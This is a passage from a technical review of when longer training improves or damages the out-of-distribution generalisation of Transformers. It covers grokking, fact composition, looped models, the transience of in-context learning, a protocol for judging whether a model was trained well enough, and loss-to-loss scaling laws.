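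Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found delayed improvement on tasks where two rules fit the training data. These included the question-formation task described earlier, in which a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, and a task that involved changing a verb's tense. The researchers trained models with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds per depth.

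At the best depth, early stopping would have ended training when average accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, accuracy was close to 90% for questions and 80% for tense. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did.

Murty and colleagues judged saturation by accuracy, not loss, so the models may still have been approaching near-optimal fit when they switched rules. A follow-up, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), emphasises the role of the training data in this switch, whereas earlier work had attributed it to the architecture or the training objective.

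### Unseen comparisons but not unseen compositions

Sometimes even very long training does not help. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer Transformers on made-up facts and on conclusions that follow from them. In the composition task, the model has to chain two facts without writing down the intermediate step. For example, it has to work out when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". In the comparison task, it has to use a separate fact about each of two people to compare, for example, their ages.

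The composition data contained 40,000 single facts. The researchers set aside 5% of these to appear in training only as single facts. The other 95% also appeared in 273,600 two-fact questions. In-distribution test questions were new combinations of facts from the 95%, while OOD questions combined only facts from the 5%.

Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, but accuracy on new in-distribution questions had not yet exceeded 9.2%. In-distribution accuracy on new questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a delay researchers call "grokking". Here it was mostly a delay in reaching near-optimal fit, since the model at 14,000 steps had largely memorised its training questions. Accuracy on the OOD questions was still zero after 2 million steps. In the comparison task, however, long training led to success on OOD questions too.

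Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the model stores its facts. They replaced individual internal states with states from other inputs and checked whether the answer changed. In the composition task, the lower layers find the first fact and pass on the intermediate person (Michelle), and the upper layers then look up the second fact. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of every fact that can come second, but training does not push them to store the 5% of facts that never appear in a two-fact question. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both facts at the same time, so one copy is enough.

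The same account explains why the model eventually stops memorising. To memorise everything, it would have to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, or 313,600 items. Chaining facts requires at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less. The model switched sooner with stronger weight decay, and also with a higher ratio of two-fact questions to single facts. At a ratio of 18, it scored 96.7% on new in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

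### Reusing the same layers

If the upper layers lack the facts they need, the model could instead run the lower layers again. A looped Transformer does this by passing its input through the same layers repeatedly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block on the same kind and amount of data as Wang and colleagues used.

With two or more loops, the models learned to answer the OOD questions. They first memorised the training set, then learned new in-distribution combinations. Only after their in-distribution accuracy was almost perfect did they begin to combine the facts that had appeared only on their own. This took about 7,000 epochs with two loops and 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer Transformer, which does as much computation as the two-loop model, never learned to answer the OOD questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not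 Enough* (2026) also finds that ordinary Transformers fail when the second fact is out-of-distribution, and that looping helps on both symbolic and natural-language tasks.

Looped Transformers don't always generalise outside the training distribution. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), one fitted its training set perfectly after 3,000 epochs but still combined facts unreliably, particularly out of distribution (OOD). Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that an ordinary looped Transformer answered at most 1.2% of OOD questions correctly. The ratio of two-fact sentences to the single facts used in them was only two in their data, compared with about seven in Kohli and colleagues' data.

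Better data can also replace much of the training time. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with shared layers, whose OOD answers became reliable only after about a million steps. When they added questions that used each set-aside fact in both the first and the second position, the models succeeded within 300,000 steps and found the intermediate entity in the same way. But this also made the test easier, because only the combinations of facts were new.

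A model's OOD accuracy can rise late in training even if the model has not learned to chain facts. When He and colleagues added questions that used the set-aside facts only in second position, OOD accuracy again rose late, but the models did not reach their answers through the intermediate entity. These models later memorised new facts without learning to combine them with old ones. Even models that did use the intermediate entity could immediately use a new fact only as the first step of a chain.

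### More reasoning steps during training

A model can also train "longer" by doing more computation on each example. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared separately trained models that could take different numbers of steps before answering. The training signal depended only on the final answer.

In the first experiment, a looped Transformer had to make four jumps through a string, starting at the last symbol, and name the symbol it reached. Each jump goes to the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol. In "abca", for example, the first jump leads to b. The sum of the positions visited was even in every training string and odd in every OOD string.

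Accuracy on even-sum strings was near 100% with about two loops, while accuracy on odd-sum strings continued to improve up to about 44 loops. This split is artificial, because odd-sum strings do not require a different method. But a researcher who chose the number of loops by in-distribution accuracy would have stopped at about two and missed the improvement on odd-sum strings.

Xue and colleagues propose two explanations. According to the first, repeating one learned function can rule out wrong solutions. Take three points with the rule 0 → 1 → 2 → 0, and leave the answer for 2 out of training. A model that can learn any function may give any answer for 2. Now suppose that the model has to apply a single function four times:

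1. After four applications, every point has reached a cycle of the function, and the function only rearranges the points on its cycles.
2. The answer for 2 can't be 2, because then 1 and 2 would both lead to 2, which is not a rearrangement.
3. It can't be 1 either, because then 1 and 2 would swap places, while applying any rearrangement of two points four times returns both to where they started.
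4. Only the correct answer, 0, is left.

Applying the function more times doesn't always help, though. With five applications, the swap becomes possible again, and with three, no function produces the correct rule. Xue and colleagues prove that for some larger sets of points, the correct rule is the only one possible for most sufficiently large numbers of applications.

They also analyse a simplified linear Transformer that estimates regression coefficients from examples. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 or 3 in training and 2 in testing. With unlimited examples in the prompt, the best model makes no error on the training variances, whether it takes two steps or four. On the new variance, its expected squared error per coefficient is 1/9 with two steps but only 1/225 with four, because the solution gets closer to ordinary gradient descent.

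The second explanation is that regularisation favours the general method over shortcuts once the model has enough steps to carry it out. Suppose the correct answer is twice the input, and the general method can multiply its input by at most 1.1 at each step. It needs eight steps, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. With fewer steps, a model can still get the training answers right by memorising them, but it will fail on new inputs. Once it has eight, the general method fits the training data too, and a penalty on memorised answers favours that method. The regulariser must penalise the shortcut more than the general method, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some natural shortcuts may escape such a penalty.

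Their second experiment used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on polynomial equations. They varied the maximum number of tokens it could write in training. In-distribution accuracy peaked at a limit of 256 tokens, but accuracy on mixed arithmetic, which was not part of the fine-tuning, improved steadily as the limit rose to 4,096. The pattern was the same when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in testing.

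With limits of 128 and 256, the model's rewards began to rise just as its responses suddenly shortened, and it learned to answer with little written reasoning. The original model could already reason step by step, so some of the difference may come from short limits suppressing this ability rather than long limits improving it.

Kohli and colleagues found a related benefit in looped Transformers trained on chains of up to 12 facts. Models trained with six loops could follow chains of up to 14 facts, and those trained with eight could follow up to 19. Both needed extra loops at test time to reach these lengths, but too many loops made their predictions worse.

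### From a general solution to a memorised one

Longer training can also destroy a general solution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained Transformers on D fixed tasks and compared their predictions with those of two Bayes predictors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the D training tasks, while the generalising predictor's covers the whole distribution they came from. For regression, these are the two predictors that Raventós and colleagues used. Wurgaft and colleagues studied three settings:

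| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next ball drawn from one of D urns | Works out which training urn it is | Counts the balls drawn so far |
| Linear regression with D sets of weights | Averages the training weights that fit the examples | Uses ridge regression |
| Label an item that appeared earlier in the prompt, from a pool of D items | Recalls the item's label from training | Copies the label from the prompt |

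With an intermediate number of tasks, the Transformers' predictions were at first closer to the generalising predictor's and later closer to the memorising predictor's. Their performance on new tasks rose and then fell, which researchers call transience. In-distribution validation would not reveal this decline, because the loss on the training tasks improves as the model memorises them.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity:

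1. They treat the Transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts.
2. The simpler predictor starts with more weight. Here that is usually the generalising one, because it doesn't have to store D tasks. The researchers estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with standard software.
3. As training continues, the weight shifts towards the predictor with the lower training loss. The evidence grows more slowly than the number of training steps N, because neural networks' loss typically falls as a power of N.

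Together, these assumptions give

log [P(memorising) / P(generalising)] = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

where ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence accumulates, and a third constant, β, affects the size of ΔC.

Suppose that α = 0.5, γ × ΔL = 0.5 and ΔC = 100. After 10,000 steps, the log odds of the memorising predictor are 0.5 × 100 − 100 = −50, so the generalising predictor has almost all the weight. The two have equal weight at 40,000 steps, and the memorising predictor has more than 99% by 44,000, so the switch is quick once it begins. If ΔC doubles, the weights become equal at 160,000 steps, four times as late. More training tasks raise ΔC and lower ΔL, and both changes delay the switch.

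The formula fits well. The researchers estimated its three constants from some training checkpoints and used them to predict the Transformers' outputs at others. Across 72 sets of conditions, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs on average and matched 92% of the classifications. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

These tests used sequences from the training tasks, so they do not show that the formula predicts individual outputs on new tasks. The length of a compressed program may also be a poor measure of how hard a solution is for a Transformer to learn. In the longest urn runs, the models moved towards memorisation more slowly than predicted.

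A good fit also doesn't prove that two separate solutions compete inside the network. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the generalising solution is approximately the memorising one without its higher-order terms. A model that gradually learns to memorise would then pass close to the generalising solution on the way, and that solution's transience would be a form of underfitting.

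Gibson and colleagues found that networks trained on more than about 256 Markov chains could memorise only some of them. A single weight for the whole model could not represent this, because the network treats some chains as familiar and others as new.

The two accounts of the task-diversity threshold also conflict. Raventós and colleagues found that extra data moved regression models with enough training tasks towards the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues report that models keep moving slowly towards memorisation even above the threshold. By their formula, models eventually switch to memorisation unless the two predictors' outputs are nearly the same. In that case ΔL is close to zero, and the switch may take longer than any practical run.

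### A decline that memorisation does not explain

Zhang and Chen found a decline that does not fit this trade-off. They built looped Transformers called Baton, which find the intermediate entity in the first loop and pass it to the second as an ordinary token embedding. The models learned single facts about two separate groups of entities but saw two-fact sentences about only one group. The OOD questions required two facts about the other group.

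The most reliable version, Baton-Q₀, answered 99% of the OOD questions when it trained only on the answer at the end of each sentence. When it trained on every token, as language models do, its OOD accuracy rose and then fell.

Memorisation could be the reason, because some of the other tokens are unpredictable. After "the mother of a's", for example, the sentence can continue with any relation of the mother, but the training set contains only some of these continuations. A model that learns which ones occur gets a lower loss than one that treats all entities alike. To remove this advantage, Zhang and Chen replaced the targets for the unpredictable tokens with probabilities. The table shows average OOD accuracy over six seeds at its peak and near the end of training.

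| Targets for the unpredictable tokens | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next token | 78% | 49% |
| Each token's frequency in the training set | 93% | 73% |
| Probabilities that treat all entities alike | 93% | 58% |
| No targets except the answer | 99% | 99% |

With the targets in the third row, a model that treats all entities alike and chains facts correctly has the lowest possible training loss. OOD accuracy still fell, so the advantage of memorising can't be the whole cause. The training loss doesn't directly measure accuracy on two-fact questions about the second group, so it cannot prevent the fall.

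At the end of training, the models still answered every single-fact question about the second group correctly, so they had not forgotten the facts. They usually found the right intermediate entity but made errors when looking up the second fact. Removing every target except the answer from the third row's two-fact sentences kept OOD accuracy at 99% or above in every run. Zhang and Chen do not know how the removed targets disrupt the second step. With a different position encoding, accuracy also declined when the models trained only on answers, though by less.

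### What determines the direction?

The effect of longer training depends mainly on whether the general rule also has the lowest training loss. If memorising gives a lower loss, longer training tends to favour it, as in the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues. If both solutions fit equally well, the loss doesn't push the model away from the general rule, and a bias towards simpler solutions can lead to it. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, which case occurs depends on the number of training prompts. The training loss always falls, but the test loss rises during training when there are few prompts and falls steadily when there are many.

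The loss-complexity formula does not explain why generalisation can come so late. If the two solutions have equal losses, ΔL is zero and the simpler one should have more weight from the start. But the models in the composition task memorised their training questions first, even though chaining facts requires much less storage. How quickly a network can find each solution must therefore matter too.

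Regularisation can shorten the delay when the general solution is more efficient, as it did for Wang and colleagues, but its effect depends on the model and the task. Weight decay pushed bracket models of different depths towards different rules, and changing the amount of weight decay did not prevent the decline in Baton-Q₀.

Larger capacity makes memorisation easier. Wurgaft and colleagues found that Transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorised larger sets of tasks, and their fitted complexity penalty shrank as width increased. The arrangement of the layers seems to matter more than their number for delayed improvement. Larger ordinary Transformers learned the composition task in fewer steps but still failed on the OOD questions, while a four-layer block run twice succeeded.

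## How do studies show that their models were trained well enough?

Longer training can improve or damage OOD behaviour, so an OOD result is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model was trained. When a Transformer fails on unfamiliar inputs, the cause may be a limit of the architecture, or just a small model and a badly chosen learning rate. Conversely, the regression models trained on many tasks solved new ones only because they had not reached the minimum of their training loss, so a model that fitted the data better might have failed.

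### How close is the model to the optimum?

The most informative evidence is the gap between the model's loss on fresh data and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. A small gap limits how often the model can be wrong on any common kind of prompt. But measuring the gap accurately requires an accurate value for the lowest loss. For some of their sources, Feder and Urbanke had to use random sampling to estimate the Bayes predictor, which achieves that loss. They accepted an estimate of its average loss only if the numerical error was below about 0.003 bits, because many of the gaps they wanted to measure were below 0.01 bits.

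All 270 of Li and colleagues' bracket models reached 99% accuracy. An accuracy threshold like this is weaker evidence than a small gap between a model's test loss and the lowest possible loss, because accuracy ignores confidence and can hide errors on a rare class of strings. The bracket labels follow a fixed rule, so the lowest possible loss is zero and the test loss equals the gap.

A flat loss curve is even weaker evidence that a model was trained well enough. The model may be on a plateau, and the learning-rate schedule can flatten the curve by itself, because the loss stops changing as the steps shrink, however far the model is from its best fit. Raventós et al. and Liu et al. lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training, and Feder and Urbanke usually lowered it to a tenth of its peak.

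### Would different training change the result?

Researchers can train for longer to test whether a result depends on when training stopped. They can continue from the final weights at the final, low learning rate, or start again with a schedule stretched over more steps. If continuing at the low rate brings little improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the updates may be too small to improve it further.

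Sweeps over learning rates and model sizes guard against a single bad setting. How extensive the sweeps need to be depends on the study's claim. Li and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, which is enough to show that equally accurate models can follow different rules, but would not establish that one-layer models can never learn nesting.

Repeated runs with different seeds show how typical a result is, but a few runs are weak evidence. If a method fails 45% of the time, five runs will still all succeed about 5% of the time. To rule out a 10% failure rate at the same 5% level, researchers need 29 successes in a row.

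Differences between seeds can also reveal unfinished training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained small image classifiers 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. He then subtracted the variance that a finite test set produces by chance, to find how much the models really differed. After 64 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points between runs, and chance alone would produce 0.145. The remaining true variation was only about 0.03 points, compared with 0.52 after four passes. Training may therefore be unfinished if seeds still differ on a large sample of in-distribution data, though some training procedures stay unstable. Agreement between seeds does not show that training is finished, because every run can stall at the same point.

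None of this shows whether a failing model could have succeeded. Liu and colleagues had further evidence for the one-bit flip-flop task. They proved that a Transformer can represent the correct rule, although this doesn't show that training can find the right weights. Their LSTM achieved perfect results, so the data contained enough information for at least one kind of network. A few Transformers trained with rare strings also made no errors, so the optimiser can find good weights for this architecture, but not reliably.

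Together, these results point to the combination of ordinary training data and the Transformer's inductive bias as the cause of the errors.

### A small model that seems to ignore the structure

Feder and Urbanke's hidden-encoding source shows how a small model can lead to the wrong conclusion. The source hides the mapping from pairs of values to the 16 tokens and changes it with every sequence. A predictor that ignores the pairs has to estimate 240 free probabilities (16 rows of 15), while one that knows the mapping has to estimate only 58. The table below gives the regret in bits after 1,024 tokens.

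| Predictor | Training sequences | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | – | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Bayes predictor | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

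The eight-layer models show that Transformers can discover the pairs, but a researcher who trained only the two-layer models could easily conclude that they do not. Two seeds of the two-layer model roughly agree, and four times as much training brings both even closer to the predictor that ignores the pairs. An OOD test of these models would have tested a predictor quite different from the one that minimises the training loss.

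One seed isn't enough to show that a model was trained well enough. Two four-layer runs with the same settings but different seeds reached 0.107 and 0.056 bits. Extra training barely helped the first run, so 0.107 bits would have looked like a limit without the second.

It is less clear why the largest models succeeded, because they were wider and deeper (26 million parameters against half a million) and also had a different learning-rate schedule. The two- and four-layer models are easier to compare, because both were trained on 6.4 million sequences with the same schedule. Regret was 0.034 bits lower with four layers in one run and 0.058 bits lower in the other, so size matters, although width changed along with depth here too.

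Feder and Urbanke suggest a way to tell a lack of training from a lack of capacity. The gap between a network and the Bayes predictor should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences if the network can represent that predictor, and level off if it can't. In the first run, four times as much training cut the two-layer model's gap from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, whereas inverse proportion would give 0.026. Doubling the training of the eight-layer model cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, close to the predicted half.

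However, the learning-rate schedules exaggerate this contrast. The two-layer models did their extra training at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The eight-layer models followed a schedule planned for the whole run, so part of their late improvement may come from the falling learning rate.

Even the eight-layer models do better at some positions than others. Their gap is about 0.002 bits after 1,024 tokens but 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256, when the evidence about the hidden table is still ambiguous. The gaps add up to about 9 bits over a whole sequence. A study of OOD behaviour after 256 tokens should therefore report the gap at 256 tokens, not the smaller one at the end.

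### A success that might disappear with more training

In Raventós and colleagues' study, regression models trained on fewer tasks came close to ridge regression and then moved towards the discrete estimator, which is the training optimum. The models that solved new tasks might have done the same with more training.

To test whether the other models were merely slower, the researchers trained a small model in separate runs of 500,000 and 2,000,000 steps. Above this model's threshold of about 2^11.5 tasks, its predictions kept approaching those of ridge regression throughout both runs, and they followed almost the same course as the predictions of a model that received a new task for every prompt.

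The researchers also measured when each model began to deviate from ridge regression. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the time before this happened grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks multiplied it by only about 1.9. If that pattern had continued, models trained on more tasks would have deviated before the end of the long run, but they did not. This is stronger evidence than a longer run alone, because the researchers could predict how long a run would be enough.

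The two ways of locating the change give slightly different results. The turning points disappear just above 2¹⁰ tasks, but more data still moved models away from ridge regression up to at least 2¹¹ tasks. So even if a model's predictions keep approaching ridge regression during one run, a run with more data might not end closer to it.

Runs with 128, 256 and 512 prompts per step behaved the same when the total number of prompts was equal, so batch size does not explain the result. The researchers also tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 and kept the largest at which training was stable. They did not use scores on new tasks to choose the rate, so the choice could not favour models that do well on them. But the chosen rate may not give the lowest training loss, which matters when the claim is that training fails to reach the minimum.

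Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that every run was finite and ended with a falling learning rate. Their evidence rules out the simplest objection, that the models succeeded only because training stopped at 500,000 steps, but it can't show what would happen with unlimited training.

### Equal losses that hide a failure

The parity experiment by Mészáros and colleagues shows that nearly identical test losses can be misleading. Strings in their first regular language start with b and contain an even number of a's. The Transformer's mean test loss was 0.277 and the LSTM's was 0.276, but when the models completed familiar prompts, the Transformer followed the even-number rule in only 39% of cases, compared with 93% for the LSTM.

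The rule contributes little to the loss. Suppose a model ignores the number of a's but is otherwise perfect. It gives half its probability to strings with an odd number of a's, which never occur, so each valid string gets half the probability it should have. This adds exactly one bit, or 0.69 nats, to the loss per string. Nearly all the other loss comes from letters that no model can predict.

Mészáros and colleagues average the loss over all positions, including padding. With 257 predictions per string, ignoring the only rule that matters here adds just 0.69/257, or about 0.003 nats, to the loss. That is less than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.005 for the Transformer and 0.007 for the LSTM, so the average loss can't show whether a model has learned the rule.

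The 39% should also be treated with some caution. The completions come from greedy decoding, and ending the string is rarely the most probable continuation, so they probably run to nearly the maximum length and may look unlike typical training strings. Results also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A direct measurement would compare the probability of ending the string after an odd and after an even number of a's.

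Mészáros and colleagues tried three learning rates, two optimisers and several model sizes, and larger Transformers did not do meaningfully better on the regular languages. This makes poor settings a less likely explanation for the poor fit, though the search was small. Whatever the cause, the Transformer had not reliably learned the training language, so its low score on impossible prompts in this language is weak evidence about extrapolation.

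The same check supports some of the other comparisons. On aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the Transformer, LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba all followed both rules on every familiar prompt. On nested brackets, the Transformer and the LSTM paired the square brackets correctly on 96% to 97% of familiar prompts, but Mamba and the xLSTM did so on only about 70%, so these two models' OOD scores on that language partly reflect incomplete learning.

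For aⁿbⁿ, the lowest possible loss is also easy to calculate. If the 128 training strings are equally likely, their entropy is ln 128, or 4.85 nats, which gives 0.019 nats per position. The LSTM, xLSTM and Mamba all reached this value. The Transformer's loss was 0.022, and the difference adds up to more than one bit per string. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.017 and an excess of about 2.5 bits per string for the Transformer.

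The Transformer's lead in extrapolation on both languages might therefore shrink or grow if it were trained to the same fit as the other models. Perfect accuracy on familiar prompts doesn't show which would happen.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its OOD score

A study can also bias its results by choosing which model to report. OOD accuracy often rises and falls between checkpoints while in-distribution accuracy stays flat, so the highest OOD score is partly due to luck.

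Suppose two designs both average 50% on an OOD test. Their scores vary randomly between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for one and 10 for the other. The best of 100 independent checkpoints would score about 63% for the first and 75% for the second, so the less stable design would look 12 points better even though their averages are equal. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours the less stable design.

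Mészáros and colleagues report best-case losses and rule accuracies that may come from different points in training, in which case no single model had both. Early stopping based on in-distribution data avoids this problem but can end training before OOD accuracy rises, as the COGS results showed.

Choosing the seed with the best in-distribution accuracy mostly selects for luck. When Jordan split an in-distribution test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. True accuracy varied more on shifted data. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, its standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

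Choosing the model on a separate set of OOD examples would remove the part of the score that is due to luck. The chosen model would still not be typical, and the study would have used information about the unfamiliar inputs to choose it. The 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums came from the best of ten runs, so it is still evidence that training can produce such a Transformer, but not that it usually does.

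### How the main studies compare

| Study | Lowest loss known? | Reported fit | Runs per setting | What varied | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feder and Urbanke, hidden encoding | Yes | Gap of 0.002 bits after 1,024 tokens for the largest models | 2 | Size, amount of training | Fixed length, final checkpoint |
| Raventós and colleagues | Yes | Small gap up to about 64 tasks, clear gap above | 4 in one side experiment | Learning rate, batch size, steps, model size, weight decay | Fixed length |
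| Mészáros and colleagues | Calculable for some languages | Test loss and rule accuracy, no gap | 5 | 3 learning rates, 2 optimisers, Transformer size | 50,000 epochs, best values reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, zero | No errors in 26,508 familiar reads | At least 25, and 500 for the baseline | Size, data, optimiser, regularisation, position encoding | 10,000 steps in the main runs |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, zero | Accuracy of at least 99% | 15 | Depth, attention heads, weight decay | Fixed number of examples |

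Feder and Urbanke measured the fit most precisely but had only two runs per setting. Liu and colleagues had by far the most runs and the best controls, but their perfect score on familiar strings is weak evidence about the rare reads on which the models failed.

### A minimal protocol

The problems in these cases suggest the following steps for a study on synthetic data:

1. **Calculate the lowest possible loss.** Give the gap on fresh data, with its unit, and leave out padding.
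2. **Measure the gap where the rule matters.** For parity, this is the decision to end the string. For a hidden source, it is each prompt length that the OOD test uses.
3. **Tune each architecture on familiar data only.** Choose the learning rate by in-distribution loss, and give every architecture a similar number of attempts.
4. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** Report the final checkpoint, or choose one without looking at OOD scores.
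5. **Train longer and train a larger model, in separate experiments.** Use a new learning-rate schedule for the longer run, and check whether the gap and the OOD score change.
6. **Report every run.** Five seeds may be enough to show that results vary, but a claim that failures are rare needs about 30 or more.
7. **After a failure, add a positive control.** Train the same architecture on data that include the difficult inputs, to show that it can learn them.

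The evidence a study needs depends on whether its model generalises out of distribution. If the model fails, the study mainly needs to show that the model had learned the in-distribution task and could have learned the out-of-distribution one. If the model succeeds, the study mainly needs to test whether it still succeeds as its in-distribution fit gets closer to optimal. The success may disappear, which would be a result about near-optimal models rather than a flaw in the experiment.

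### Can a negative result ever be conclusive?

One objection to such a protocol is that it has no clear stopping point. Whenever a Transformer fails, someone can say that it would have succeeded with another learning rate, a larger model or ten times as many training steps. If researchers blame every failure on poor training, no experiment can show a limit of Transformers.

The objection is right about claims that no Transformer could ever succeed, which need a proof, such as the continuity theorem for copying long strings. An experiment can support only a narrower claim about a stated training procedure and range of settings. For example, Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 models with at least 25 runs per setting, so they covered at most about 400 settings. Only training on the rare strings came close to removing the errors. If those settings had been a random sample of all reasonable ones,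 this result would suggest that fewer than about 1% of reasonable settings work. They weren't, so the search does not rule out that an untried method would work.

A comparison can still be informative when the search for a Transformer recipe that works is incomplete. The LSTM solved the flip-flop task with the same optimiser settings as the Transformer. Even if someone later finds such a recipe, the LSTM didn't need that search.

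Tuning only on in-distribution data also gives the search a stopping point. Once the gap to the optimal loss is close to zero, including on the tokens that matter, in-distribution loss can no longer guide tuning. Anyone who continues until the OOD score improves is selecting the model on OOD data, and is no longer testing how models chosen only for in-distribution fit generalise. Researchers who stop when the gap is close to zero can report a negative result as a failure rate among near-optimal models from a given procedure, which others can test by repeating the procedure with new seeds.

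## Does lower loss predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs in large language models?

Language models with lower loss tend to do better on other text and on benchmarks, so loss is a useful guide to average behaviour, but a much weaker guide to how a particular model responds to a particular unusual prompt. Researchers can't settle the question as they do with synthetic data, because a protocol like the one above requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for natural text.

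### Two missing quantities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. He argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data.

The published figures are log-perplexities, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* are average log losses in nats instead of bits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on one fixed, held-out set of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.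 The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Each of these numbers is the entropy of the code plus the model's excess loss, and nobody knows how large each part is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself raises this "unknown floor" as a difficulty.

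Differences in loss between models are more informative, because the code's entropy cancels when we subtract one model's loss from another's on the same code. GPT-4's excess loss must have been at least 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15 nats per token, or about 0.22 bits. The bound E/m then allows an average excess of 22 bits on a class of prompts that makes up 1% of the code. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would do better, so GPT-4's loss guaranteed nothing about such a class. For the best model so far, we have no lower loss to subtract, so its excess could be large or tiny.

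The subtraction is only approximate if the models split text into tokens differently. For example, a total loss of 900 nats on a file is 0.90 nats per token if the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it is split into 900, even though the model predicts the file equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's numbers may not correct for the new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o.

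At least on this code, most of these models do not appear to have reached the saturation regime, in which Reizinger and colleagues argue for studying language models. In the fit by Cotra and colleagues, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Average loss on new text can't fall below the text's entropy, so models whose successors improved this quickly must have been well above it.

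The probability of a prompt under the training distribution is also unknown. In the chess experiment, the researchers could remove every position with three white queens, but nobody can search trillions of words for every paraphrase of a question, and companies rarely publish their training data.

One substitute is text that people wrote after the training data ended. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured loss only on such text, using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This ensures that the samples weren't in the training data, but not that they differ much from it, since most of what people write this month resembles what they wrote last year.

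The synthetic method can show that loss does not determine a behaviour without using either quantity. Researchers need only two models that have the same loss but differ in that behaviour, whatever the entropy is.

### From loss on one text to loss on another

As models get larger and train on more data, their loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. If C is the computing power used in training, the losses on two data sets A and B are roughly

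L_A = E_A + a × C^(−α)

L_B = E_B + b × C^(−β)

where E_A and E_B are the levels at which the curves flatten out. Solving the first equation for C and substituting the result into the second gives

L_B = E_B + K × (L_A − E_A)^κ

with κ = β/α and K = b/a^κ. This shifted power law is the usual form of a loss-to-loss law, which predicts a model's loss on one data set from its loss on another.

If E_A = 1.8, E_B = 2.0, K = 1.2 and κ = 0.9, the loss on B falls from 3.20 to about 2.64 when the loss on A falls from 2.8 to 2.3. A researcher who had fitted the curve to small models could predict the loss of 2.64 on B without testing a large model on B.

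E_B is the loss at which this way of training would stop improving on B, not the entropy of B. If a model trained only on English, its loss on Finnish would level off at a high value, however large the model became. The law can therefore fit perfectly even if the model stays far from optimal on the unfamiliar data.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what changes such relations, both between pretraining data sets and between pretraining data and downstream tasks. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, optimisation settings, tokenizer and architecture generally had little effect. Even switching between Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, which is not a Transformer, made little difference.

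In the example, a larger model is further down the same curve, but changing the training data can change the curve. If new training data raised E_B to 2.4 and changed nothing else, a loss of 2.3 on A would correspond to a loss of 3.04 on B instead of 2.64. Loss on familiar text therefore predicts loss on other text mainly among models with similar training data.

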